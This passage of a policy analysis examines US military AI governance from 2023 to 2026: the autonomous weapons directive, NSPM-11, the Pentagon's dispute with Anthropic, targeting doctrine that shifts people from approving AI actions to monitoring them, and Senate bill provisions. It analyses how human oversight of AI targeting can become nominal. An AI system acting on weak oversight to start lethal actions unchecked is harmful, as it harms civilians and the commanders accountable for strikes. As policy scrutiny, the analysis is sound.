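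Defenders of the revision mostly argued that it made the process usable. Kahn (2023) wrote in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that people inside and outside the Pentagon had mistaken the old directive for a ban, and that some leaders treated the review as a barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association expected the clearer procedure to give programme managers a "green light". Mary Wareham, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, agreed that the directive would make them easier to develop. The two sides expected similar effects but disagreed about whether they were good. A clear procedure could improve safety if it brought into the review weapons that their developers would otherwise have avoided or abandoned, but without public figures nobody can tell whether this happened.

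### The 2024 memorandum and "any lawful use"

President Biden's administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. This policy was broader, covering AI across the national security agencies and not only in weapons. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* reports that it emphasised protecting human rights, civil liberties and privacy. A framework issued with the memorandum told agencies not to use AI to remove the human in the loop from steps critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. That rule required a person to be present but did not test how well the person could judge a machine's output.

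The Trump administration prioritized speed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued a memorandum that called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". That month's policy also required the Pentagon's AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Until then, a company could attach its own conditions to a model it sold the military, much as it did for other customers.

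The new contract term does not require anyone to review a machine's output, leaving that to the law and Pentagon policy. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in making them. Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change that policy without asking Congress or its suppliers.

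### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, whose model Claude was already part of Maven, refused to drop its conditions that the military not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that the best AI models were still too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might one day be important for defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data the government may lawfully buy.

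Pentagon officials answered that they did not want to use AI for either purpose and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected mainly to letting a private company decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

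The Pentagon had a good argument about authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither has much say over a company's terms of service. A supplier could also change its terms during a war. But officials said they did not plan either use, which made it less clear why they needed the right to both, and a promise about present plans does not bind a later secretary.

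Anthropic's argument about reliability was also good, because developers usually know more than commanders about how their models fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control requires someone to have that knowledge and accept responsibility for its use. A developer that sells a model for use in a weapon, knowing it is unsuitable, would create the kind of gap they described.

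But Anthropic's condition on weapons also required only that a person be involved. The military could have met it by having one officer approve 1,000 targets a day from a list that Claude had helped to prepare. The condition would have ruled out the most extreme case, in which no person is involved, but it would not have changed the quality of human review in the Iran war.

### The order to update the directive

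On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the earlier memorandum "outdated" and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

NSPM-11 made the government's position in the Anthropic dispute a general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency can make exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the White House. The memorandum criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to obtain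 the most advanced models from several suppliers. Using several suppliers would reduce any one company's power to impose conditions, whatever the courts decide about Anthropic.

The memorandum also forbids agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This partly addresses Anthropic's concern, but it does not cover surveillance that is lawful only because the law is out of date. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information about how to protect civil liberties in practice.

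The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, and required a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum states that America's competitors use AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", a charge Work had made in similar terms a decade earlier, but it never mentions human judgment as a standard for the United States. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition would cover an officer who watches a swarm and can recall it, and perhaps also one who discovers a mistaken strike and corrects the software before the next one.

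Other parts of the memorandum could improve human review. Officials had 120 days to create a training curriculum that covers the limits of AI and to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. If the tests also covered the people who use the software, the Pentagon could find out how many errors they catch, but the memorandum describes only the testing of the systems themselves.

There is a reasonable case for reviewing the directive every year. The Pentagon left its substance unchanged from 2012 to 2023, while machine learning advanced greatly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. But frequent revision also makes it easier to relax a rule gradually. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warned that the standard of civilian protection could gradually fall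 as armed forces get used to accepting limited human judgment.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. In mid-August the Department of War's own list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 version, and no newer text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, since NSPM-11 did not require publication and called for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

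Secrecy would be a change, because the United States has for years cited the directive as evidence of its openness about autonomous weapons. The timing would also be awkward, because commanders of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command will need to know which weapons require approval.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, Katrina Manson disclosed in Bloomberg on 25 June. The revision opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), whose *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* summarised the Bloomberg report and the internal documents behind it.

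The doctrine envisages a possible move to systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. According to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet that also relayed the report, people start actions under the current rules, but the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI might require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision came from several years of study and drew on lessons from a range of situations. Sputnik has an interest in making American policy look reckless, so its account deserves caution, especially on fully autonomous systems.

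Much depends on what counts as an action. A mistake wastes a few minutes if the software is only redirecting a satellite to photograph a warehouse again. Software that launches a missile is part of an autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive and would normally need the senior review. Between these two cases, the software might propose a target, assign an aircraft to it and start preparing the strike, with a person joining after most of the work is done. Doctrine guides how commanders fight and does not by itself exempt a weapon from the directive, but an official updating the directive would naturally want it to permit what is expected under the doctrine.

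Moving people from approving to monitoring also changes what the system does when they are too busy to respond. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes in an hour, five of them wrong, and an officer has time to examine 40. If each strike needs approval, the other 60 wait, or the officer approves them knowing they are unchecked. If each strike goes ahead unless the officer stops it, all 60 happen unexamined, and on average three of them are wrong, even though the officer is just as careful.

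The existing arrangement also has a drawback, because some of the 60 strikes that wait may be against missiles about to launch. This is why monitoring has long been accepted in missile defence, where operators soon learn whether the computer was right about an incoming missile. They cannot confirm as quickly whether it was right about a building on a target list. The public accounts of the doctrine do not describe how many actions one person would monitor, or how the Pentagon would check that the person was still paying attention.

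According to CNN, Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. His claim could remain true under the new doctrine in a narrow sense, if choosing not to stop a machine counts as a decision.

### The Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress could set firmer limits through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that its provisions emphasise human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, but also largely endorse the Pentagon's interest in lethal autonomous weapons and urge it to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Much of the language came from Democrats Chris Coons and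 Jack Reed.

The bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. This would write into law a limit related to the rescinded 2024 guidance. The bill would also ban the use of AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The second ban resembles Anthropic's condition on surveillance, but Congress would set it.

The bill would prohibit using AI to plan attacks in conventional war without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This could be the most important provision, because decision-support software is used to plan attacks. It would extend the directive's standard to programs like Maven that the directive may not cover. But as NOTUS noted, the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve. A commander who approved a target list after reading it for a minute could claim to have incorporated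 judgment, and a court or an inspector would have little basis for assessing the claim.

Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision that would write the 2023 directive into law. The Pentagon could then no longer weaken those rules by itself, and any later update would have to stay within them. This would keep the rules stable while the administration wants to remove barriers to deployment. But it would make the directive's gaps harder to close, including the exemption for escort drones and the freedom it allows for software outside weapons. Small Wars Journal described the directive as requiring human oversight of autonomous weapons, which is fair if oversight can mean a decision made before launch.

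Horowitz, by then out of government, was not especially worried about the Pentagon's own update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force. His trust is reasonable for a weapon that might hit its own side. Commanders have less incentive to notice when software adds a few wrong buildings to a long target list, since the strikes still look successful from the air.

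The bill would also require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress and to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. These duties would be easier to enforce than a general requirement for human judgment, because Congress would know whether it had received a report. They might also produce the first regular evidence of how autonomous weapons fail.

In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. The House writes its own version of the act each year, and the two chambers have to agree on one text. These provisions can therefore change or be dropped before the act becomes law.

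The definition of an incident would need particular care. If Congress asked only about weapons that select their own targets, the Pentagon could leave out a strike like the one on Minab. A more useful report would cover any strike that used AI to find or recommend its target. It would record the software's recommendation, what evidence the reviewer saw, how long the reviewer spent on it and whether anybody checked the result afterwards.
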